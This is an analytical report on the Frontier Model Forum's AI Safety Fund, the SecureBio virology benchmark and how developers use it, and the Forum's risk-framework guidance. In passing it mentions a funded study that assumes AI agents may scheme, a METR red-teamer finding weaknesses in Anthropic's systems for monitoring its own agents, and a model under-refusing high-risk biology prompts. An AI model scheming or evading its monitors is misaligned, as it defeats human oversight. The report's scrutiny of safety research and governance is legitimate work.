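Meridian was an unlikely AI funder. Since 1997 it had been a non-profit consultancy on climate, food systems, public health and disaster planning, bringing together parties who disagreed. Meridian Prime, the affiliate that held the programme, had been nearly inactive, and Cause IQ records that for fiscal 2023 it filed the electronic postcard that the US tax authority reserves for the smallest non-profits. Meridian offered the companies an administrator independent of them, though it had said in its launch statement that it planned to draw on the technical expertise of the Forum's members.

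The Meridian Institute (2025) blamed a shrinking pipeline of work and the funding climate for American non-profits in its closing notice, and its chair said it was "out of runway". It laid off most of its staff and planned to finish by the end of September. The Forum dates the announcement to June 2025, but Meridian's notice is from May 12. The AI Safety Fund told applicants on its old website that the Forum would take over and announce the results of the round in progress. It presented the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" as an advantage.

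The Forum's staff know which tests developers lack, and a company is more likely to use research when its own engineers helped choose the question. Meridian did not have these advantages, so the Forum may be the better manager if the Fund's purpose is to change what developers do.

The move still ended the Fund's independence. Representatives of the member companies make up the Forum's board, so the companies whose models the grantees test now control the body that funds the grantees. These companies include Amazon and Meta, which are not among the Fund's listed donors. The Forum stated on an earlier version of its *AI Safety Fund* page that Meridian Prime ran the programme independently. The current page omits both that statement and the promise about critics. The Forum may still keep the promise, but researchers no longer see it there when they decide what to propose.

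It isn't clear who chose the 11 grantees. Applications closed while Meridian was in charge, but the Forum announced the results. The December announcement mentions "a rigorous review process" without naming a reviewer, so Meridian's reviewers may have ranked the proposals before the handover, or the Forum may have restarted the review. The projects don't seem to have been chosen to spare the companies embarrassment. Apollo's project is based on the assumption that the companies' agents may scheme, and the University of Illinois is measuring how dangerous agents become when they can operate a computer. But we can't tell from the list whether any of the 90 or so rejected proposals would have embarrassed the companies more.

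Nobody seems to have added money since the move. As of August 2026, the Forum's page listed the same eight donors and the same "$10 million+". The Forum used to write that support for the Fund "comes from" these donors and now writes that it "has come from" them. It has also removed the form for researchers interested in future rounds, and it plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects" aimed at urgent bottlenecks. The Forum's list of updates up to February 2026 has nothing on the Fund after the December awards. This is consistent with the Fund spending its last money, though donors could have added more privately.

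The change of manager may discourage gifts. Meridian Prime was a charity, but the Forum is a business league, and American private foundations have to monitor grants to business leagues more closely than grants to public charities.

The Forum also pays for some research outside the Fund. It announced in *Latest from the FMF* (June 2025) that it was funding a large laboratory study with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics. The study compares how well novices with an AI model and novices with only the internet carry out a multi-step laboratory procedure. The announcement doesn't include the cost, but with an income of $3 million a year the Forum can't afford many studies like it.

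### Other money for outside safety research

The companies have also put money into a larger, government-run programme. The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend, received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and has announced its first 60 grantees. It has £27 million available, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*, gives OpenAI's contribution as $7.5 million and also lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business as backers.

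At that exchange rate, the £27 million is worth about $36 million, three times the Fund's total. OpenAI's contribution is more than seven times the gift to the Fund that appears in public records. About 7.5% of applicants succeeded, a slightly lower rate than the Fund's. The first 60 grants would average £450,000 if they used all the money, but they probably didn't, because Cummings reported that a second round would follow in the summer of 2026, with grants of £50,000 to £1 million.

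The British programme also differs in that a government institute manages the money, which comes from companies and several other funders. A grantee who finds something damaging about an OpenAI model therefore does not depend on OpenAI's appointee for the next grant. The institute has its own interests, but it doesn't sell the models. The Fund had a roughly similar arrangement under Meridian.

Private philanthropy is larger still. Good Ventures' *Grants Database*, which records the giving of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, lists a $3.39 million grant to the University of California, Berkeley, in June 2025 for a benchmark of AI's offensive hacking skills. That grant was about two-thirds the size of the Fund's whole second round, which also covered that subject. In the same month, Good Ventures gave $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on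 AI safety. This was more than twice the Fund's total, although the money was not for research.

Tallinn also gives on his own account. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 grant list includes $1,305,000 from him to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. That is more than any single gift to the AI Safety Fund on public record.

The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller fund that had made AI safety grants since 2017, decided in 2026 to close and give away its last $3.7 million or so. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that few others made such grants when the fund started, and that several funders now do so in volume. About $0.9 million of that money goes to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which will support AI governance research as well as technical work, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. The Foresight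 Institute planned to give $1.5 million to $2 million a year. The AI Safety Fund's two rounds averaged about $4.6 million a year over 2024 and 2025, so while it was making grants it was larger than these specialist funds but much smaller than the Alignment Project and Good Ventures.

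## What became of the research the Fund paid for

At least one of the Fund's first 12 grants paid for something that leading developers now use routinely. SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about laboratory work with viruses. The Frontier Model Forum presents it as the Fund's main example, and it is the only project Meserole names in his annual letter. The annual report describes one other product of the first round, a collection of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats from the company Nemesys Insights. The report gives no results for the other ten grants.

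### How the virology test works

Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next, and 221 of the 322 come with an image. SecureBio wanted to measure the practical knowledge that researchers pick up from colleagues, because most older tests of AI models asked for textbook facts. The questions cover methods that virologists use every day in legitimate research, some of which could be misused. SecureBio left out general laboratory techniques and a small amount of material it considered too dangerous.

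According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Each had done at least a year of graduate research, and the average was almost six years. Other experts reviewed and edited every question in a double-blind process. SecureBio then had non-experts search the web for the answers and removed the questions they could answer. The whole process eliminated more than a third of the original questions.

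In the version that developers usually report, each question comes with four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. With five statements there are 32 possible selections, so a random guess succeeds about 3% of the time. Respectable performance also scores low, because someone who judges each statement correctly three times out of four will get all five right only 24% of the time.

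That is close to how the experts did. SecureBio gave each expert questions from the fields they considered their strongest, and they averaged 22.1%. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), 36 experts took part, and one at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%.

By the time SecureBio published the test in April 2025, AI models had already overtaken the median virologist. The first to do so was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024. OpenAI's o3, the leading model at publication, beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. In April 2026, SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 before its release, and it became the second model to beat all of the virologists, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

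| Who took the test | Score | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists (average) | 22.1% | SecureBio |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 33.6% | SecureBio |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | SecureBio |
| o3 | 43.8% | SecureBio |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47.7% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, before release | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, before release | about 54% | SecureBio |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | OpenAI |
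| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 58% | Anthropic |

A gap of a few points between the top models means very little. When Anthropic updated its software for running the test, Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, so the two swapped places. Refusals also distort the scores, because a model that won't answer gets no credit. OpenAI also calculates an upper bound that counts every refusal as correct, which raises GPT-6 Astra's score to 63.1%, equivalent to about 24 more correct answers. Anthropic avoids the problem by including versions of its models without the usual safety training.

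It is less clear what a high score means. The answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and individual experts disagreed with it more often than SecureBio expected. Models have learned from the whole field's writings, so they reproduce its consensus well. SecureBio also noticed a few questions on which models consistently gave answers that differed from the key, and began to wonder how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard. Any errors in the key might partly explain why the best scores have risen so slowly in 2026, since a model gets no credit for a correct answer when the key is wrong. Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 all scored between 56% and 59%.

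SecureBio also says that the test does not measure danger directly. A model that gives good advice about a failed experiment may be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory, and only studies with novices can show whether it helps them. The Forum's laboratory study with Sentinel Bio addresses this question.

### Which developers use it

Anthropic and OpenAI have both made the test part of their procedures, which is the second grade of adoption. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, includes it among the tests for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Anthropic set the threshold at the experts' average of 22.1%. Opus 4.5 scored more than twice that, and Anthropic kept ASL-3 in place. Anthropic also writes in the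 card that major labs share the test through the Forum, which is the best evidence of the Forum's own role.

The decision that the test is most likely to have changed is Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, the first time the company had applied that level. *System card*, a summary of the weapons section of Anthropic's report, lists ten kinds of test, including the virology questions. The decision seems to have depended more on a trial that compared people working with and without the model on a task about acquiring biological weapons. According to *Claude 4*, a technical primer on the model, people without it scored 25% on average and people with it scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic's limit was 2.8 times, and the company thought the result too close to that limit to rule out the danger. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*,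 its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, likewise explained that the company was not certain the model posed a severe risk but could not exclude it.

The virology score can't have settled the matter by itself, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already scored 33.6%, well over the 22.1% threshold, and still ran under the weaker ASL-2 protections. This is consistent with Anthropic's rules, which treat most of its tests as "rule-out" tests. A low score on such a test shows that a model is safe in some respect, but a high score only means that the test can no longer show this.

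The Claude models in Anthropic's recent reports all score about double the threshold or more on the virology test, so everyone knows the result in advance and it can't change a decision. In 2026 Anthropic uses the test mostly as supporting evidence. In its report on Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that the automated tests, together with its other evidence, supported keeping the safeguards. For Mythos 5.1, the virology questions were one of three automated tests of whether the model could help with known biological weapons, and Anthropic concluded that the model "may cross" the threshold.

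Such verdicts affect users. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Fable 5 passes virology requests to Claude Opus 5, so biologists can't yet use Fable 5 for professional research. The virology test is a small part of the evidence behind such safeguards.

OpenAI's frontier AI framework rates a model "High" if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, and the virology questions are one of four tests for that level. OpenAI also took the threshold for these questions from SecureBio's data. It estimated the 80th percentile as 31%, rounding up the 78th-percentile score of 30.8%.

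| Test for the High level | Who made it | Threshold | GPT-6 Astra | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | SecureBio | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | FutureHouse, adapted by OpenAI | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | OpenAI with Gryphon Scientific | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | OpenAI with outside scientists | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

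Astra passed three of the four tests once OpenAI had allowed for refusals, and OpenAI applied its High safeguards as a precaution. It would very likely have done so without SecureBio's test, since Astra also passed two of the other three. SecureBio's test could become more important, however, because OpenAI thinks the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench may have become too easy and is considering retiring both. If it did so and added no new tests, SecureBio's would be the only one of these tests to put Astra above the threshold, though OpenAI also relies on red-teaming and laboratory studies.

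Google has reported a version of the test, but there is less evidence about how it uses the result. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compared developers' reports with STREAM, a checklist of what a good report on a chemical or biological test should include. Counting partial credit, Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro scored at most 5 out of 19 applicable criteria for any one test, and the virology test was one of two that scored 5. Anthropic's report on Opus 4 scored 11 out of 23 for its best-reported test. Google may well use the virology score in its decisions, but its public reporting does not support a grade higher than the first.

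Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, write that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's tests in model reports or risk frameworks. They do not say which company cited which test, so Meta and xAI may have used the virology questions or something else from SecureBio's collection. Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list, and it isn't clear whether either uses the virology questions.

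xAI does not belong to the Forum, and neither does Reflection AI, an American developer that released its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes the text-only part of the virology test, with an expert average of 21.1% for comparison. A safety consortium should want this kind of spillover. SecureBio can also test a publicly available model without any help from its developer, and its public dashboard, which SecureBio launched to track scores in biology, covers nine companies.

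The test's difficulty partly explains its popularity. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* listed it among the three most common public tests of biological risk and found that models had nearly reached the maximum score on the other two. Developers could still use the virology questions to compare models when older tests had stopped distinguishing between them.

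### The bacterial benchmark and the grants of 2025

Nemesys Insights organised its bacterial prompts around the steps an attacker would have to complete. This was meant to show at which steps a model's help would matter most, so that developers could put safeguards there. The prompts come with a tool for running them and recommendations for reducing the risks.

In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum described the Nemesys benchmark as finished, but said that the dataset, the tool and the research papers had to wait for a review of whether publishing them would spread dangerous information. It repeated this almost word for word in its annual report that December. Caution is reasonable with such material, but SecureBio, which had the same problem, gives the virology dataset to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers without posting it openly. This also makes the questions less likely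 to end up in a model's training data. It isn't clear whether any developer has used the Nemesys benchmark, or whether the companies have had private access to it.

The 11 grants of 2025 are harder to judge, because many of the teams will have only just finished their projects.

SecureBio's second grant, for testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm, is the most likely to have produced work that has already reached a developer. SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 included two tests of agents, ABC-Bench and ABLE. Both existed in 2025, and SecureBio presented several of its benchmarks at a conference that year, so they probably owe little to the grant, which it received in November. In a newer test, ReproBAIT, an agent must rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific paper that describes it. SecureBio included this test in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release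 Testing Report* in mid-2026. The grant could have funded it, given the timing, but SecureBio has not linked the two.

A developer's use of a grantee's work proves little about the Fund. For example, OpenAI adapted 108 questions from ProtocolQA, a dataset from FutureHouse, a research organisation that develops AI for science. Anthropic runs a group of FutureHouse's tests that includes ProtocolQA. FutureHouse published the dataset and the tests before it received anything in the 2025 round.

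| Grant | Output | Known use by a developer |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, first round | Virology Capabilities Test | Part of the procedure at Anthropic and OpenAI; Google and Reflection AI report it |
| Nemesys Insights, first round | Bacterial benchmark, about 1,000 prompts | Unclear |
| SecureBio, 2025 (harmful tasks by agents) | Possibly ReproBAIT | SecureBio ran ReproBAIT on GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI |
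| FutureHouse, 2025 (AI-designed experiments) | None announced | Only of its older tests |
| Caltech and Faculty AI, 2025 (biosecurity) | None announced | Unclear |
| Morgan State, University of Illinois and Nemesys Insights, 2025 (cybersecurity) | None announced | Unclear |
| FAR.AI, 2025 (gap between safety and attackers) | None announced | Unclear |

The grants for monitoring and governing AI agents are just as new. Their influence will be harder to trace because developers publish scores from outside tests but rarely credit outside research for the design of their own monitoring systems.

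### Would it have happened without the Fund?

All public information about the Fund's part in the virology test comes from the Forum. SecureBio names no funder in its own account of how it built the test. Mueller and Donoughe thank the Forum for several grants, but those were for research on AI agents, operational security and follow-up to earlier pilot projects. The timing is consistent with the Forum's version, since SecureBio recruited many of its question writers at the American Society for Virology's meeting in June 2024, about two months after the Fund announced its first round.

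The Forum hasn't published the size of the grant. If it was near the first round's average of $333,000, it came to roughly $1,000 per question, which would be cheap for a test that at least two leading developers have built into their procedures. SecureBio may also have had other money for the work. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published the test jointly with SecureBio, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, and presumably contributed at least staff time.

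In 2025 SecureBio won a multi-year grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, sold licences for its tests to several AI companies, and took on government work in the United States and the European Union. Its AI team tripled in size. Others were willing to pay for SecureBio's work after its virology test became well known, but this is weaker evidence that they would have paid in 2024. The Fund's grant may have mattered most because it came early. Without it, somebody would probably have funded a similar test, but perhaps a year later, and Anthropic might not have had it for the Opus 4 decision.

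Developers would have tested for biological risk anyway. OpenAI's report on o3 included results from ProtocolQA and from the company's own long-form questions on biological risk. OpenAI also had 12 scientists with PhDs set the human baseline for TroubleshootingBench, whose 156 questions test much the same skills as SecureBio's. It could therefore have got a virology test without a grant programme.

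A company could not easily have made a test that its rivals also run. Each company has a reason to prefer its own questions, and outsiders can't compare scores on tests that only one company uses. SecureBio's questions came from outside the companies and had an independent expert baseline, and the Forum gave the companies a trusted way to share the test. Having a shared test is probably the grant's largest effect, though the companies have not made full use of it. Anthropic and OpenAI set different thresholds from the same expert data, 22.1% and 31%, and run the test under different conditions.

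SecureBio's success has also brought it closer to the companies it evaluates. It receives grants through the Forum, sells licences to developers, and tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before their release with access that OpenAI provided. It has still published findings unfavourable to OpenAI. After GPT-5.6 Sol's limited release, SecureBio reported that the model refused only 66% of the high-risk biology prompts it should have refused, compared with more than 90% for the best systems.

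## The Forum's guidance on risk management and whether members follow it

The Frontier Model Forum can't afford much research of its own, so its main product is written guidance. By the end of July 2026, it had published 18 issue briefs, five technical reports and one research update. Member companies supply much of the expertise for these documents.

### From working group to technical report

The Forum's four workstreams have become five, since the menu on the Frontier Model Forum's *Updates* page now includes one on nuclear risks.

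- AI-Bio covers the misuse of models to create biological threats.
- AI-Cyber covers AI-assisted hacking and the use of AI to defend against it.
- AI-Nuclear has produced one research update, in January 2026.
- AI Security covers the protection of the models themselves and of the systems that developers train and run them on.
- Frontier Frameworks covers how developers design and apply their frontier AI frameworks.

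The Frontier Model Forum's documents usually begin with expert discussions. In biology, bi-monthly meetings of specialists from inside and outside the companies helped the Forum write three issue briefs between December 2024 and May 2025. An issue brief is a short paper that defines terms or records what the members agree on. On frameworks, the Forum published four briefs, then four longer technical reports. Experts review all the cyber papers before publication because details about hacking can help attackers, according to the Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* page. The Forum invites comments on its technical reports, but only after the members have settled the text.

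The Forum also often avoids saying which companies follow a practice. Phrases such as "some developers may choose" are common, so a reader can't tell whether one member follows a practice or five do.

### The four reports on frameworks

The four reports came out between April and August 2025 and follow the steps a developer takes under its framework. The developer tests a model, compares the results with a threshold, adds safeguards, and may bring in outsiders to check the work.

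The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) covers testing. It describes three kinds of assessment, and a developer can start with the cheapest and go further only if it can't rule out danger:

- Relative capability assessments compare a new model with an older one. If the new model consistently does worse on biology tests than a model already considered safe enough to release, the developer can stop there. This takes days.
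- Bottleneck assessments check whether the model has a skill that experts think attackers lack, such as guiding a novice through a laboratory protocol. They take from a few days to a couple of weeks.
- Threat simulation assessments have people work through a safe imitation of an attack, with and without the model. The Forum considers them the most direct measure of risk but too expensive to run on every model.

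SecureBio's virology questions are a bottleneck test, and the trial that Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Opus 4 comes closer to a simulation.

*Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes two kinds of threshold. A capability threshold marks an ability that could enable extreme harm if the developer released the model without extra safeguards. A deployment threshold is the standard that the model and its safeguards must meet together before release. Crossing a capability threshold therefore doesn't stop a release by itself, but the developer must then show that its safeguards are good enough. A similar standard can apply to further training.

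Developers also have to decide what to compare a model with. A fixed baseline, such as what attackers could do in 2023, keeps the standard constant. A moving baseline counts only what the new model adds to the tools already available, so danger can build up in small steps, which the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose a developer will accept a rise of up to 15% in a novice's chance of success. If five models in a row each raised that chance by 10% over the previous one, all would pass against a moving baseline, but together they would raise it by 61%. Against a fixed baseline, the second model would fail, because two 10% rises compound to 21%.

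The Forum also says that fixed baselines could hold back a careful developer while rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards, but it leaves open whether to use them.

*Frontier Mitigations* (June 2025, copy on Longterm Wiki) covers technical and procedural safeguards across a model's development. A month later, the Frontier Model Forum sorted safeguards against biological misuse into types in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) and stressed that they need support from protections elsewhere in society.

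The last of the four, the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), describes three jobs that outside testers could do. They can check the developer's own work, for example by repeating a test on which a model scored just below a threshold. They can apply their own methods, including attempts to break the safeguards. Or they can lend expertise that the developer lacks. The Forum recommends all this "where appropriate" and presents the report as an account of current practice "rather than prescribed standards", so a member that never hired an outside tester would not contradict it.

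### The biosafety threshold of May 2025

*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, an issue brief dated May 12, 2025, contains one of the Forum's most concrete recommendations. A model crosses the threshold if it could significantly help people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they could use, and its developer should then consider further risk assessments or extra safeguards. The Forum didn't call for a pause, and it pointed out that information alone may not get an attacker a laboratory or dangerous materials.

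It also advised developers to weigh several tests together, and listed five abilities as strong signs that a model may have crossed the line:

- reasoning like an expert about possible threats
- helping to acquire materials and equipment
- helping with design and formulation, including fixing failed protocols
- helping with release
- doing biological research on its own

All six members had written their own thresholds before the brief came out, and the Forum printed them in an appendix. Several of these thresholds cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, collected the wording again in December 2025 for its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic's current text is in its frontier AI framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

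| Member | Threshold in May 2025: the model could help | Compared with | Later wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon | public research and tools | Unclear |
| Anthropic | people with a basic science or engineering background obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons | online resources of 2023 | July 2026: chemical and biological weapons only, with potential for catastrophic damage |
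| Google | an actor with few resources cause mass casualties | no baseline in the threshold | December 2025: actors with few or moderate resources; baseline without generative AI |
| Meta | small groups of low or moderate skill carry out complex chemical and biological work | existing tools, including other frontier models | Same in December 2025 |
| Microsoft | a person with, for example, a science education (High) or a low-skilled one (Critical) develop and deliver a known CBRN threat | tools now available, including open-weight models | Same in December 2025 |
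| OpenAI | people with basic technical training create known biological or chemical threats | tools of 2021 | Same in December 2025 |

Every member's procedure already resembled the Forum's guidance on the day it was published, because the Forum had based the guidance on those procedures.

Anthropic updated its policy two days after the brief, but it only changed a footnote about which insider threats its security standard covers. Google's new wording is the most likely sign of the Forum's influence. The Forum had called the right baseline an open question, and Google's threshold now includes a baseline. But Google also dropped the word "significantly" and extended the threshold to better-resourced attackers, and the brief recommended neither change.

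Companies outside the Forum use nearly the same line. Magic, an AI coding start-up, refers to a non-expert who could make a pandemic agent with the model's help. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, refers to someone with only introductory biology experience. The Forum pointed readers to similar discussions by researchers since 2023, so members and non-members probably drew on the same earlier work.

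The Forum could have contributed most by defining "significantly". It wrote in the brief that a consensus on the word "may be useful". Nine months later it published *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), its first technical report on a single type of risk. The report found broad agreement on two dangers: models that help non-experts carry out sophisticated attacks, and models that carry out whole attacks by themselves. It also repeated the brief's sentence about "significant" uplift word for word.

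Anthropic set a limit of 2.8 times in the Opus 4 trial, so a numerical limit is possible. Even a provisional figure from the Forum would let outsiders see which members were stricter.

### Outside testing and pausing

Members seem to rarely cite the Forum's guidance openly. In the Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic credits the Forum for sharing the virology test, not for guidance. The clearest citations are those the Forum makes to its members' frameworks, which it lists among the sources for its report on capability assessments, along with work by METR, the RAND Corporation and the British and American AI safety institutes.

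The members differ most on outside testing and on stopping work. The table combines METR's December 2025 findings on stopping work, METR's list of companies it has piloted risk assessments with, and the Forum's June 2025 summary of how members respond to rivals. The entry on Anthropic's response to rivals comes from its July 2026 policy.

| Member | Conditions for stopping, December 2025 | What happens if rivals use weaker safeguards | Pilot with METR |
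|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Release only | Baseline moves, since Amazon counts only what its model adds to public tools | Yes |
| Anthropic | Release and development | Won't commit to its strictest recommendations alone | Yes |
| Google | Release and development | Its own measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones | Yes |
| Meta | Release and development | Baseline moves, since Meta counts only harms that existing tools don't allow | Yes |
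| Microsoft | Release and development | Baseline moves, since Microsoft counts only what its model adds to available tools | Not named |
| OpenAI | Release and development | May adjust its safeguards, but must say so publicly and stay more protective than the rival | Yes |

Every member has kept the option to do less if its competitors do less. The Forum seems well placed to fix this because competitors could in theory act together, but a joint promise to stop work would raise the antitrust problem. In 2025 the Forum suggested a milder approach, in which each developer would keep its safety standards at least as strict as those already common in the industry and share enough information for others to do the same.

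Anthropic's policy shows how quickly a commitment can change. In the original version, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic replaced the policy on February 24, 2026, 11 days after the Forum's report had quoted the old cyber threshold. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate.

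This did not conflict with the Forum's guidance. Eight months earlier, the Forum had given nearly the same reason for doubting fixed standards. Its guidance also set out the other side of the question, so no decision by a member would have conflicted with it.

Anthropic goes well beyond the Forum's guidance, which calls for outside testing "where appropriate". It now publishes Risk Reports on its models and aims to have independent experts review them. Since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that appoints some of the company's directors, has been able to request these reviews and must approve the reviewers. METR has reviewed parts of the reports. One of its staff also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Microsoft is not on METR's list, but it may use other testers.

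A company's framework can also trigger action without help from the Forum. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the Critical level needs safeguards even during development. This comes close to the third grade of adoption, but the rules are OpenAI's own rather than the Forum's. The framework already included the Critical level ten months before the Forum's cyber report.

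### Audits of the published commitments

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers, including all six Forum members. The researchers worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored every company on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published the passages they based the scores on.

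Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" by combining the best score that any company had achieved on each criterion. If one company scored 60% on testing and nothing on governance, and another did the reverse, each would average 30%. The peer ceiling would be 60%, because a company could reach that score by copying the first company's testing and the second's governance. The ceiling for the 12 frameworks was 54%, three times the median.

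| Area | Peer ceiling | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 54% | 21% |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% |

The gap is widest in governance, where closing it requires no new science. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. The Forum's four reports contain little on governance beyond a few pages on keeping testers separate from the people who build models and decide on releases.

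The researchers also found that companies used phrases such as "may consider" when discussing a pause, and that some had weakened commitments without clear justification. They scored every company under 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

These scores rate written policies, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. Choosing the criteria and assigning the scores also involved judgment. The researchers think low scores may be natural in such a young field. The audit also came before Anthropic's rewrite. METR's findings are more favorable, partly because METR records only whether a policy contains an element at all. It found some conditions for halting a release in nine of the 12 frameworks and for halting development in eight.

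Reports on individual models vary in a similar way. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* compared OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025, and found that each included useful details missing from the other two. The Forum had published a brief that March on which test results to make public, which to share only with trusted experts and which to keep private. The companies had only weeks to act on it, so the differences are weak evidence that they ignored it.

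### Seoul and the new laws

In its annual letter, the Forum claims "a key role in pioneering frontier AI frameworks". The dates don't support much of that claim. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, a month before the Forum hired its director, and OpenAI followed late that year. METR says it introduced the idea. The Forum published its first brief on frameworks and their tests in July 2024.

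By then governments had become involved. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, 12 companies had published one, including all six Forum members. The other six had probably signed too, in which case six of the 14 signatories outside the Forum had kept this part of the promise.

Membership may explain some of the difference, because the Forum requires applicants to publish their guidelines for managing risk. But its members are also among the largest developers, with the most staff and public attention, and the Forum linked its members' published safeguards to the Seoul commitments.

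Laws now require frameworks as well. Developers can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, under which they must give regulators a framework with measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. GovAI describes the companies' voluntary frameworks as a foundation for both laws and for New York's RAISE Act. Because the law now requires frameworks, the Forum deserves little credit for its members still having them in late 2026, whatever part it played before.

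OpenAI's behaviour suggests that the law now has more influence than the Forum's guidance. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to show how its practices match the Californian and European rules, and kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. The new framework has risk tiers for hacking, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is not among the three areas on which the Forum found agreement in 2025, so the addition most likely comes from the law. Anthropic also handles legal requirements in separate documents.

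Fining a company for breaking its own framework may backfire, though, because it gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep its promises vague.

### The case for writing down common practice

The Forum can fairly say that it never claimed to be setting rules. It called the threshold report a "survey" and the report on capability assessments a "snapshot", and a good record of common practice is useful in itself. Members used different names for much the same threshold, and a shared vocabulary makes their policies easier to compare. The Forum's table of biology thresholds, for example, makes it easy to see that OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline and Anthropic a 2023 one. The reports also give a free, tested method to companies new to the subject and to legislators who want to know what developers can already do.

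Recording a practice can also change behaviour. Once the Forum has described something as normal, a member that doesn't do it has to explain why to its own staff and to regulators. This effect would be hard to see from outside and strongest at companies that adopted frameworks late. If the Forum instead demanded much more than its members already did, they might ignore the guidance or stop paying their dues.

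The weakness of this approach is that a consensus can't be stricter than its least willing member will accept. The Forum could publish the strongest version of each practice that any member already follows, name the company, and ask the other five to adopt it or explain why not. The peer ceiling suggests how much members could improve by copying existing practices, although some of those practices come from companies outside the Forum.

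## The Forum's information-sharing agreement and jailbreak ratings

The Forum can publish guidance only once its members agree on the text, but one company can warn another about a flaw without either accepting a common standard. In July 2023, the founders tasked the Forum with building secure channels for such warnings, and in March 2025 all six members signed an agreement to use one.

### What members may share, and with whom

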